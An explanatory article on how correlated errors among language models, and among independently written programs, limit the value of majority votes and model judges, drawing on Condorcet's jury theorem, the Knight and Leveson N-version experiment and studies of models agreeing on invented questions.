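# Correlated hallucinations across language models and the limits of cross-checking

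## How cross-checking works and what shared errors do to it

Language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently, and many people who rely on them use one model to check another. They put the same question to several models and keep the most common answer, or they ask a second model to grade the first model's answer. This practice, called cross-checking, works to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, and cross-checking can then make a wrong answer look confirmed.

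### Hallucinations and the checks on them

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they fit a neural network to a huge collection of text until it reproduces the text's language patterns and many of its facts. In post-training, they refine the model to answer questions, follow instructions and, ideally, make fewer things up. Many newer systems also write out intermediate steps before their final answer, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) links this practice to better performance in mathematics, coding and science.

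A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a language model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking three popular models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a title that would suit a machine learning thesis, but none got the title or the year right. Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucinations to training and grading that reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Even the most restrained models sometimes guess. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall by Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, as a share of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. The lowest rates among leading models are about 4%. The most accurate model on the test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79% of the questions correctly and either declines or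 gives a wrong answer on the rest.

The three models gave different dissertation titles, so anyone who compared them would have known that at least two were wrong. Cross-checking is useful in cases like this. If all three had given the same wrong title, the comparison would have been falsely reassuring.

Cross-checking takes three main forms. In a vote, several models, or several runs of one model, answer the same question separately, and the most common answer wins. In a review, a second model (the "judge") reads the first one's output and grades, accepts or rejects it. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports that judges now grade benchmarks, filter training text, provide rewards in post-training and monitor deployed systems. In a debate, models read each other's answers and arguments, revise their own over one or more rounds, and finish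 with a vote or a verdict. These forms are often combined, for example in a panel of judges that votes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The case for asking more than one model goes back to a 1785 theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out the modern version, in which a group decides by majority between two options, one of them correct. The theorem assumes that every voter has the same probability p of being right, that p is greater than one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right the more voters there are (keeping the number odd, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

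If three voters are each independently right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, more often than any single voter. With nine such voters, the majority is right 90% of the time, and with twenty-one, 97%.

*Jury Theorems*, a handbook chapter by Dietrich and Spiekermann, describes an extension to more than two options in which voters can be right less than half the time. Each voter only has to be more likely to pick the correct option than any particular wrong one, because the wrong votes are split among several options while the correct votes all go to one. This advantage is lost when many voters share the same wrong answer.

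The benefit of voting depends on the voters' errors being independent. In the model used in *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a paper on trading signals from language models, the majority accuracy of three voters falls steadily as the correlation between their errors rises, from Condorcet's value when the correlation is zero to p, the accuracy of a single voter, when it is one. With a correlation of 0.4, the majority of three 70% accurate voters is right 72.2% of the time, a gain of 2.2 percentage points over a single voter, compared with 8.4 points for independent voters.

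The same paper points out that correlations between pairs of voters do not determine how accurate a majority of three will be. The 72.2% figure relies on one standard assumption about how the errors cluster. With each voter's accuracy at 70% and every pairwise correlation at 0.4, majority accuracy can be anywhere between about 57% and 83%. It is lowest when no voter ever errs alone, because the majority is then wrong whenever any voter is. It is highest when errors occur either in a single voter, whom the other two outvote, or in all three at once. A single correlation figure is therefore only a rough guide to how much accuracy a panel loses to shared errors.

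Correlation also makes unanimous votes more common but less reliable. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) observe in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that a panel in which everyone is right looks exactly like one in which everyone is wrong. Three independent voters who are each right 70% of the time agree unanimously 37% of the time, and they are right in about 93% of those cases. With a correlation of 0.4, under the same assumption as before, they agree 62% of the time and are right in about 80% of those cases.

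### False agreement between two checkers

Error correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to mistakes. Write 1 for every item a model gets wrong and 0 for every item it gets right, do the same for a second model, and correlate the two columns. The result, r, is 0 when the mistakes fall independently and 1 when they fall on exactly the same items. (Two models with different error rates cannot reach 1, since the weaker one must make some mistakes alone. At error rates of 10% and 5% the most they can manage is 0.69.)

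Now suppose two checkers look at the same claims, and a claim passes if both accept it. Gorbett and colleagues use the name false agreement for the event that both accept the same false claim. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each checker wrongly accepts. Then the rate of false agreement is

p₁p₂ + r √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The term p₁p₂ is the overlap expected by chance, and the remainder is the extra overlap due to correlation. With both error rates at 10%, the chance overlap is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. The square root is 0.09, so a correlation of 0.4 adds 3.6 percentage points, for a total of 4.6%. More than four times as many falsehoods get past the pair as would if their errors were independent, even though each checker is just as accurate.

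A user, though, wants to know how many of the claims that pass are false. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 claims are false and, for simplicity, that the checkers accept every true one.

| Check | False claims that pass | All claims that pass | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |
| One checker | 20 | 820 | 2.4% |
| Two checkers, r = 0 | 2 | 802 | 0.25% |
| Two checkers, r = 0.4 | 9.2 | 809.2 | 1.1% |
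| Two checkers, r = 1 | 20 | 820 | 2.4% |

If the errors are independent, adding the second checker cuts the share of falsehoods among accepted claims by a factor of ten. At r = 0.4 it cuts the share roughly in half, and at r = 1 it removes no more falsehoods. These shares barely change if the checkers also mistakenly reject 10% of the true claims, with the same correlation (0.3% for independent errors and 1.3% at r = 0.4). The proportion of false claims matters far more. If 800 of the 1,000 claims were false, a pair with r = 0.4 would accept 37 falsehoods alongside 200 truths, so more than 15% of the accepted claims would be false.

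The two checkers' accuracy scores are not enough to determine which row of the table applies. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of error rates of 10% and 5%. False agreement is 0.5% if the errors are independent, but ten times higher, at 5%, if the better checker makes only mistakes that the other also makes. The same arithmetic gives the share of one checker's errors that the other exposes by disagreeing. When both checkers have a 10% error rate, that share is 90% at r = 0 and 54% at r = 0.4.

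A checker's accuracy matters as well as how different its errors are, so the checker with the most different errors is not always the best choice. For the pair with 4.6% false agreement, halving the correlation lowers false agreement to 2.8%, while halving both error rates lowers it to about 2.2%. If the less correlated checker is also less accurate, with r at 0.2 but an error rate of 25%, false agreement rises to 5.1%.

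### What a panel of many voters is worth

With two checkers, the damage from shared errors is limited because the pair can do no worse than its better member. For larger panels, a useful summary is the effective number of votes, which is the number of independent voters that would carry as much information as the k correlated ones.

The reasoning runs through the variance of the vote share. With k independent voters of accuracy p, the share of correct votes has variance p(1 − p)/k, which shrinks towards zero as the panel grows, so that the share settles ever closer to p. If the voters have an average pairwise correlation r, that variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)r, as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) sets out. So k correlated votes fluctuate as much as

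k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones would. Survey statisticians have long used this correction for samples whose members resemble each other, and Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applies it to panels of model judges, with the result that the title gives away.

| Voters | r = 0.1 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 7.7 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
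| No limit | 10 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

The bottom row is 1/r because, as k grows, the 1 in the denominator and the difference between k and k − 1 stop mattering, and the k's cancel. At r = 0.4, any number of voters is equivalent to at most two and a half independent ones, and nine voters already provide most of that. The count measures information, not accuracy. It also treats all pairs as about equally correlated, so a panel with one voter much less correlated with the rest may do better than its average correlation suggests.

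Panel accuracy has a ceiling when some questions mislead nearly everyone. Suppose voters are right 90% of the time on three quarters of all questions and 10% of the time on the misleading quarter, so that each is right 70% of the time overall, as in Condorcet's example. A large panel is almost always right on the ordinary questions but almost always wrong on the misleading ones, where majority voting amplifies the error. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed 75%, whatever its size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general result that if voters are competent on more questions than not, larger groups do better, but their reliability tends to a limit below certainty unless voters are competent on every question. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for language models, whose committees keep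 some error at any size when their mistakes are positively correlated.

### Two routes to correlation

Models can come to share an error before they have any contact, or one can pick it up from another.

Errors that models share before they see each other's answers are easier to overlook than errors that spread through contact. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, voters who never speak to each other may still not be independent. A secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but it doesn't remove causes that act on all the voters, such as the same misleading witness or the same habits of thought. If one juror is wrong, that is some evidence that the witness was misleading, and so that the other jurors are wrong too. Language models can easily share errors in this way because their developers use much of the same text and similar methods. In *Do Large Language Models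 Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for example, the models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Some errors spread only when one model reads another's message. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this by having one model draft an answer and giving the draft to a second model, which also had its own evidence, such as passages of text or the layout of a database. They identified 2,667 cases that the second model could get right from its evidence alone. Showing it the draft turned 297 of these (11%) into wrong answers, and in the worst combination of model and test the figure was 32%. In 77 of the 82 reversals they audited, the second model had given the same wrong answer as the draft. Having it commit to an answer before it saw the draft did not solve the problem. The drafts also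 helped on many questions that the second model would otherwise have missed, so cutting off all messages would lose that benefit.

Some influence of this kind is tolerable. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a model in which each voter copies an opinion leader with probability f and otherwise votes independently, with probability p of being right. When the leader is wrong, a voter is still right with probability (1 − f)p. As long as that exceeds one half, a large enough group overrules its leader. For voters who are right 70% of the time when voting independently, the limit on f is about 29%, and above it the group adopts the leader's mistakes. Groups of language models may have no single leader, but repetition can have a similar effect. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes how one unsupported claim grows into a false consensus as other models repeat and endorse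 it.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, put both routes into one formula. Let r₀ be the correlation between the models' answers before any of them has read another's, and let α be the fraction of the remaining disagreement that each round of reading removes. After t rounds the correlation is roughly

1 − (1 − r₀)(1 − α)ᵗ.

With a starting correlation of 0.4 and α at 0.3, two rounds of discussion raise the correlation to 0.71 and lower the ceiling on effective votes from 2.5 to 1.4. In their experiments with copies of one small model, the correlation on arithmetic word problems rose from 0.51 to 0.78 after the copies read each other's answers. On hard multiple-choice questions, it was already 0.97 before discussion, which left little disagreement to remove. These figures measure agreement between answers, right or wrong, so they are not strictly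 error correlations. The single rate α also covers both models that adopt correct answers from their peers and models that abandon correct answers of their own. Discussion can therefore improve individual answers while reducing the amount of independent information in the group.

Hiding the models' answers from each other stops errors from spreading but does not remove errors the models already share. An experimenter cannot tell from the final answers alone whether an error spread or was already shared, and has to find out what each model would have said without the others. Bertalanič and Fortuna did this in their opening round, and Gong and colleagues did it by withholding the draft.

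## Independently written programs that failed on the same inputs

Software engineers encountered shared errors decades before anyone compared language models. In the 1970s, some of them proposed having several teams write the same program separately, running every version on each input, and taking the majority's output. They called this N-version programming, where N is the number of versions. The idea came from hardware, where engineers had long installed spare components in case one failed. Spare copies of a program would all contain the same mistakes, but versions written by separate teams might contain different ones.

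By the mid-1980s industry was using the method. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed. To avoid working out correct answers for tests, some engineers also proposed running two versions on many inputs and treating the output as correct wherever the versions agreed. Researchers had done this in two early experiments, so they could not have noticed a mistake that both versions made.

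### Knight and Leveson's experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the first large test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson collected 27 versions of one program, nine from students at the University of Virginia and eighteen from students at the University of California, Irvine. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against an incoming missile. It had to check fifteen geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and produce 241 yes-or-no results.

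All the students worked from the same specification, which an earlier experiment had helped clear of ambiguities. They could consult any reference book but not each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not filter out the same mistakes from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results was wrong.

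Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Exactly two programs failed on 551 of these inputs, three failed on 343, and eight failed on two of them.

Some overlap would occur by chance. Knight and Leveson used each version's failure rate to calculate the probability that two or more would fail on the same input if failures were independent. This is 1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₀ is the probability that no version fails and P₁ is the probability that exactly one does. According to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), this gives about 127 joint failures over a million inputs. The observed number was ten times that, and 100.5 standard deviations above it. A gap of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

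A common teacher or textbook at one university can't explain the result, because every shared fault that Knight and Leveson found involved versions from both universities. One Virginia version failed on only 71 inputs, and two Irvine versions failed on all 71.

About half of the 45 faults in the programs involved more than one version. Some programmers tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. This made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, all 37 on inputs where the first also failed. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give wrong results in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. That fault made two versions fail together on only eight inputs, so programs that share a mistake can still fail on different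 inputs.

### The dispute over the experiment

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and his former students. Knight and Leveson quote them at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). The critics argued that the programs were written in a casual classroom process with too little testing, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own experiment, which had six versions in six programming languages. Only two of the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs were identical.

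Knight and Leveson answered that their versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, lower than any rate their critics had published. The 200 tests were only an entry check after the students had done their own testing. They also objected to counting identical faults, because a vote compares outputs, and two programs had failed on the same input because of different faults in unrelated parts of their code. The critics had never tested for independence. Their 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the critics' teams little room to differ. Identical faults were rare in the critics' programs before acceptance, but later tests of the same programs found five more faults, two of them identical. These numbers are too small to prove much, but they are consistent with the 1986 paper's suggestion that testing catches individual slips more easily than common misconceptions.

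The strongest evidence against the critics is a NASA-led experiment in which the failures of 20 program versions from four universities were again not independent. The teams used a development method close to the one the critics recommended, and one of the critics, John Kelly, took part.

Knight and Leveson counted a vote as failed whenever most of the versions failed, whether or not the wrong outputs matched. A critic argued that a vote gives a wrong result only when the wrong outputs match. Knight and Leveson replied that a system without a usable output has failed anyway, which is true of a missile defence system. But when someone compares answers from language models, such as the three titles that models gave for Kalai's dissertation, it matters whether the wrong ones match. The exception is a single yes-or-no question, where wrong answers always match.

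Voting reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment, and they never claimed that it was useless. A single version failed on average about 700 times in a million, and a majority vote of three failed about 40 times. If the versions had failed independently at the same rates, the vote would have failed about once. These figures are averages, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that some groups of three did considerably worse than some single versions.

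### Why unequal difficulty is enough

Independently written programs can still tend to fail on the same inputs if some inputs are harder than others. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) proves this with a model of the population of programs that teams might write for a given task. Let t(x) be the share of those programs that fail on input x. A program picked at random from the population then fails on x with probability t(x), and on a random input with probability E[t], the average of t over the inputs that arise in use.

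Now pick two programs, separately. On a given input x, the choice of the first has no bearing on the second, so both fail with probability t(x)². Averaging over inputs gives E[t²]. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

P(both fail) = E[t²] = E[t]² + Var(t).

The term E[t]² is the probability that both programs would fail on the same input if their failures were independent. The variance is the amount by which the actual probability exceeds this. It is never negative, and it is zero only if t is the same on practically every input, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

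Suppose that half of all programs fail on 1% of inputs and that none fail on the rest. Then t, the share of programs that fail on a given input, is 0.5 on the hard inputs and 0 elsewhere, and a program picked at random fails on 0.5% of inputs on average.

| | Calculation | Joint failures |
|---|---|---|
| If failures were independent | 0.005² | 1 in 40,000 inputs |
| With the hard inputs taken into account | 0.01 × 0.5² | 1 in 400 inputs |

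The two programs fail together 100 times as often as they would if their failures were uncorrelated. If one program fails, the input must be one of the hard ones, so the other has a 50% chance of failing too, instead of 0.5%. The correlation between their errors, which in this model is Var(t) divided by E[t](1 − E[t]), is about 0.5. This correlation arises even though neither program was copied from the other and the two fail independently on any particular input.

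Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, illustrates the intuition with two emergency cooling pumps. If one fails to start, conditions are probably bad for pumps of that kind, so the other is more likely to fail too. For flight software, the bad conditions might be a landing in severe wind shear, where every team finds the right response harder to program than in level flight through calm air.

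The correlation between programs' failures depends on how much difficulty varies across inputs, not on how high it is. If every input had a 50% chance of making a randomly chosen program fail, programs would fail half the time, but independently. Very reliable programs can be strongly correlated if their few failures fall on the same few inputs. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population of programs that fail on two in 10,000 inputs on average, with no input causing more than 10% of them to fail. A majority vote would need five versions to get its failure rate below one in a billion if failures were independent, but seventeen with the varying difficulty they assumed.

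Adding versions can even make failures more common. On inputs where t is above one half, majority voting amplifies the error, as it does on the misleading questions in the previous section. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, failures were rarest with seven versions and became more common beyond that.

The theorem describes the average over all possible pairs of programs. A particular pair may by chance never fail together, as happened with many pairs in the 1986 data. A high t(x) also doesn't show why so many programs fail on x. The calculation may be hard, or every programmer may have learned the same wrong rule. Knight and Leveson's test can't distinguish these causes either, because it assumed that a given program was equally likely to fail on any input. Language model researchers now argue over how much of the overlap in models' errors comes from the difficulty of the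 questions.

### What deliberately different methods can do

Eckhardt and Lee's two programs come from the same population. In practice, a project manager can require one team to use a different language, a different algorithm or a different way of testing. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to this case. Each method has its own population of programs and so its own difficulty function, t_A for method A and t_B for method B. A program from each then fail together with probability

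E[t_A · t_B] = E[t_A] · E[t_B] + Cov(t_A, t_B).

Unlike a variance, the covariance can be negative. This happens when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easier than average for the other. The two programs then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard for each of two methods, A and B, and half of a method's programs fail on each of its hard inputs. If no input is hard for both methods, a program from A and a program from B never fail together. If half of A's hard inputs are also hard for B, the two programs fail together half as often as two programs from the same method, but still 50 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. They fail together less often than under independence only if fewer than one in a hundred of A's hard inputs are also hard for B. When failures are rare, then, two methods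 must have almost no weaknesses in common to do better than independence.

Different methods are still worth using when the covariance is positive. The product t_A · t_B is never larger than the average of t_A² and t_B², so a mixed pair fails together no more often than same-method pairs do on average. The benefit is less reliable in a majority vote. Suppose three methods each always fail on a different two of three hard inputs. Two of the three versions then fail on each hard input, so the vote is wrong on all three inputs, although any single version is wrong on only two. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for choosing methods for a majority vote.

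A manager also rarely knows where a method's weak points lie. Measuring t_A and t_B would take many programs by each method, all run on the same inputs. Littlewood and colleagues report that the correlation between difficulty functions was positive in Knight and Leveson's data. It was negative in a second experiment that used deliberately planted errors, but they call that case rather contrived. Testing the finished pair doesn't solve the problem when the required failure rate is extremely low. Even 99% confidence that a system fails at most once in 10,000 uses requires about 46,000 uses without a failure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at extremely low failure rates.

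### The experiment repeated with language models

Language models have made extra versions of a program easier to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running programs. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests and were then tested on a million random inputs. All figures below the second row are per million inputs.

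| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures of a single version | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures of a majority of three | about 40 | 131 |

The agents' programs were better individually, but voting helped them less. Voting cut the agents' average failures to a third and the students' to roughly a seventeenth. One program, which failed 10,469 times, accounts for more than half of the agents' failures, and two correct programs could outvote it. Voting did little to correct the mistake that many programs shared. About a third of all possible groups of three failed at least once, and those groups failed on 416 inputs on average and never on more than 419.

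Most of the shared failures came from the same geometric error. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, a program needs the smallest circle that contains them. Many of the agents' programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which is much larger when the points form a long, flat triangle. Ron and colleagues found this error across programming languages and agent systems. They also paired programs from different agent systems, using only programs that had failed at least once. In 87 of the 158 pairs, both programs had failed on exactly the same inputs. Using another company's agent evidently did not amount to using a different method in Littlewood and Miller's sense.

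A single specification can't show how common shared failures are. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve mostly small or older models write programs for 224 contest problems, and discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. On average, 88% of the remaining programs were fully correct. A majority vote of five raised this to 91%, which is 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have brought. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was only 24%.

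To account partly for difficulty, they analysed ordinary inputs separately from extreme ones, such as the largest input a problem allows. Failures overlapped more than chance predicts on both kinds of input, and more strongly on the extreme ones. Mixing models reduced the overlap, especially among the stronger models. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when the new prompt asked for an unconventional solution.

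## Models that answer each other's made-up questions

Two programs may fail on the same input because the input is hard, and two language models may give the same answer to a factual question because both know it. Some researchers have tried to exclude both explanations by giving models questions with no true answer. If the models still agree, they must have something else in common.

### Questions about things that do not exist

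Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Imagination*, had 13 language models write multiple-choice questions about invented concepts and answer one another's questions. The work first circulated in 2024, and the models came from four families of that period: GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3.

The models wrote two kinds of questions. For a direct question, a model had to write a hard question about a completely made-up concept in a given subject, such as physics, as if the concept were real. It supplied four options and marked one as correct. For a passage question, the model first wrote a textbook paragraph explaining an invented concept, then a question that the paragraph would answer. Each of the 13 models wrote 20 questions of each kind on each of 17 college subjects, for a total of 8,840 questions.

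Every model then answered all the questions, including its own, in a fresh session. It saw each question with its four options shuffled, but not the paragraph or the key (the option the question's writer had marked as correct). One of GPT-4o's questions was which celestial event heralds the return of the Enlightened Sage Paulasha in the sacred texts of the Zorban faith, with options including an eclipse of twin moons and a dance of solar serpents. Random guessing would match the key 25% of the time.

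The models matched the writer's answer on 54% of direct questions and 86% of passage questions. All 169 pairings of a writer with an answerer beat chance on both kinds. The lowest rate for any pairing was 39% on direct questions, and rates on passage questions ranged from 67% to 96%. These rates leave out questions that a model refused to answer, usually because the concept seemed fictional. Models refused 2% of passage questions and 11% of direct questions. Counting refusals as misses would lower the direct average to about 47%.

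Models matched the answer key slightly more often when the question came from their own family. On direct questions, they matched 57% of the time on their own questions, 55% on those from another model in the same family, and 53% on those from a model in another family. This advantage nearly disappeared on passage questions. The match rate varied more with which model wrote the questions, averaging 66% on Mistral Large's direct questions and 45% on Llama 3 70B's.

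Cross-checking compares two models' answers with each other. If each model matches the key on 86% of the same questions, the two must agree on at least 72% of them. Someone who asked two models from different companies these passage questions would therefore see them agree most of the time about things that do not exist.

### Explanations that fall short

Zhou and colleagues looked for simple rules that could produce such high scores. They guessed the answers to 340 of the questions themselves and tested whether the answer marked correct tended to be the longest option. For the four models whose weights they could download, they also measured perplexity, which is how improbable a piece of text is according to a model. They gave each model the question without the options, then picked the option with the lowest perplexity as an answer.

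| Way of choosing | Direct questions | Passage questions |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 25% | 25% |
| The researchers' own guesses | 35% | 55% |
| Option with the lowest perplexity | 32–34% | 49–56% |
| The 13 models | 54% | 86% |

Always choosing the longest option would do little better than chance on direct questions. On passage questions, the key was the longest option more than half the time for most writers, but the rule would still score about 30 points below the models. Option order can't explain the matches, because the researchers had shuffled the options. Restoring the writer's original order raised the average match by only about three points on direct questions and one on passage questions.

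None of these rules is enough alone, but a model can use several clues at once. The researchers noticed a few while guessing. Sometimes only one option repeated the invented term, or shared part of a word with it, as "cytoplasm" does with "nucleocytokinesis". Sometimes one option differed in tone from the rest. A question about a made-up theory of "Narrative Resonance" asks which factor does not help a story resonate with readers. Three of the options are universal experiences, archetypal themes and symbolic motifs, and the fourth, adherence to literary conventions, stands out. No one has tested how well a model could guess by combining such clues. The human scores don't show this either, since the guessers were three AI researchers, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledged in their 2024 preprint, and they had to cover subjects from accounting to religion.

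A variation on the experiment suggests that clues in the wording account for much of the difference between 54% and 86%. The researchers had the models write questions about imaginary stories, either directly or after writing the story out. The models matched the key on 54% of the direct questions, as before, and 58% of those based on a written story, a gain of 4 points compared with 32 for textbook concepts. A likely reason is that the name of a concept hints at how it works, whereas a detail in a story could be almost anything.

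Clues of this kind don't easily explain the remaining 54%. One story question asks what message was hidden in an antique locket, and offers map coordinates, an old photograph, a secret code and a heartfelt apology note. The intended answer is the secret code, but nothing in the question points to it, so a model that does better than chance on such questions must tend to favour the same details as the question's writer.

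Real knowledge may also have helped the models answer some of the questions. Mistral Large's chemistry questions include one about which element is most likely to undergo quantum tunnelling to form a compound with a noble gas. Quantum tunnelling is a real effect, and light particles tunnel more readily than heavy ones, so a chemist would probably choose hydrogen. Web searches found nothing relevant for over 90% of the invented concepts, so a minority may have been real.

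Multiple choice makes agreement easier, so the researchers also removed the options and let the four GPT models answer freely. GPT-4o scored each answer 100 if it was equivalent to the key, 50 if it was equivalent to a wrong option, and about 0 if it was unlike any option. The averages were 40 for direct questions and 61 for passage questions. An average of 40 could mean that 40% of the answers matched the key or that 80% matched a wrong option, with the rest matching nothing. It is also unclear how much any two answers on the same subject, such as physics, would resemble each other, which could be measured by scoring answers to a different question on that subject. The results suggest that the models' free answers overlap, but don't show by how much.

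### Older and newer models

Some earlier models could not match the key. GPT-NeoX 20B, a 2022 model with 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network), scored 26% on direct questions and 29% on passage questions. The base version of Mistral 7B, which has about a third as many parameters and no post-training, scored 48% and 82%, as did the base version of Llama 3 8B. So neither size nor post-training can explain the ability.

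Zhou and colleagues think the main cause is that developers now train on much the same text, and on far more of it than GPT-NeoX's developers used. The scores fit that explanation, but GPT-NeoX may also have been bad at multiple-choice questions of any kind. It would then have scored near chance even if it had the same tendencies as the newer models. Its scores on ordinary exam questions would help distinguish these explanations.

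This evidence comes from models from 2023 and 2024. Zhou and colleagues left Gemini, Qwen and models trained to reason at length for future work, and no one appears to have published a replication on models from 2025 or 2026. Asking the GPT models to reason step by step before answering made almost no difference, but that is a weak substitute for testing models trained to reason that way.

Studies of what newer models invent freely have mixed results. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked models from three families for biographies of fictional experts, using 30 prompts per model version. Gemini 2.5 Flash named its expert Aris Thorne in 93% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 used Elena Vasquez in 66%. The GPT models used Elara Voss most often, but in at most 23% of any version's answers. Preferences also changed between versions, and Elena Vasquez fell to 10% in Claude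 Opus 4.7. If a user asked models from two of these families to name an expert and both made one up, the names would usually differ, which would reveal the invention.

Models may be more alike in the stories they write. IFLScience's *AI Is Obsessed With A Lighthouse Keeper Called Elias Thorne* describes an analysis that found the name Elias in more than a quarter of 20,000 stories by four popular models. The figure pools all four models, so it doesn't show how often each one used the name.

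### Choosing a letter after a random string

Zhou and colleagues' fictional questions still had meaning that a model could use. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues tried to remove that meaning in *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026), a paper mainly about voting. They generated 10,000 random strings of 32 characters, showed each one to several models and told them to choose A, B, C or D, with no question in the prompt.

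They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two models would reach by chance given how often each picks each letter:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0 when two models agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Several pairs of models had clearly positive values, and the highest was 0.35. If both models in that pair used the four letters equally often, they would agree 25% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.35 would mean they chose the same letter 51% of the time. The pattern was similar whether the models always gave their most probable answer or chose answers with some randomness.

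The correction for chance agreement matters because many models may favour one letter, such as C. That would make them agree often, but it would also raise chance agreement, so it would not produce a positive kappa. The two models must be responding to individual strings in the same way.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that models share "inductive biases", meaning tendencies to generalise in particular ways, and they point to similarities in architecture. Their experiment shows that models can agree without sharing any knowledge of the answer, but not that architecture is the reason, because the strings may contain a hint. The example in the paper has three d's and no a, b or c. With nothing else to favour one letter, a model might well choose D, and so might a person.

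Such hints would be common. If the characters come from the 94 printable ones on a standard keyboard, about 94% of the strings contain at least one letter from A to D in upper or lower case. Suppose two models each follow the same hint on a share s of the prompts, independently of each other, and otherwise pick letters at random. If the hints point to all four letters equally often, the models' kappa is s². A kappa of 0.35 then requires each model to follow the hint only 59% of the time. Repeating the test with strings that leave out these letters would show whether this happened.

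### Choosing the same option and believing the same falsehood

Models that have to choose an option may pick the same one without believing it, just as two students who both guess C on an exam may share only a feel for how teachers write questions. The random strings contain no claim about the world, so agreement on them can't be a shared false belief. Since no choice was wrong, a kappa of 0.35 also doesn't mean an error correlation of 0.35.

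Zhou and colleagues' models often recognised the fiction when they had a way to say so. With a fifth option stating that the concept did not exist, they chose it on 59% of direct questions and 28% of passage questions. The researchers also showed them the invented paragraphs and asked whether each described a real concept. On average the models correctly said no 55% of the time, with a range from about 0% for Mistral 7B to 80% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. (A model that doubted everything would score 100%, so these figures would mean more alongside the models' answers about real concepts.)

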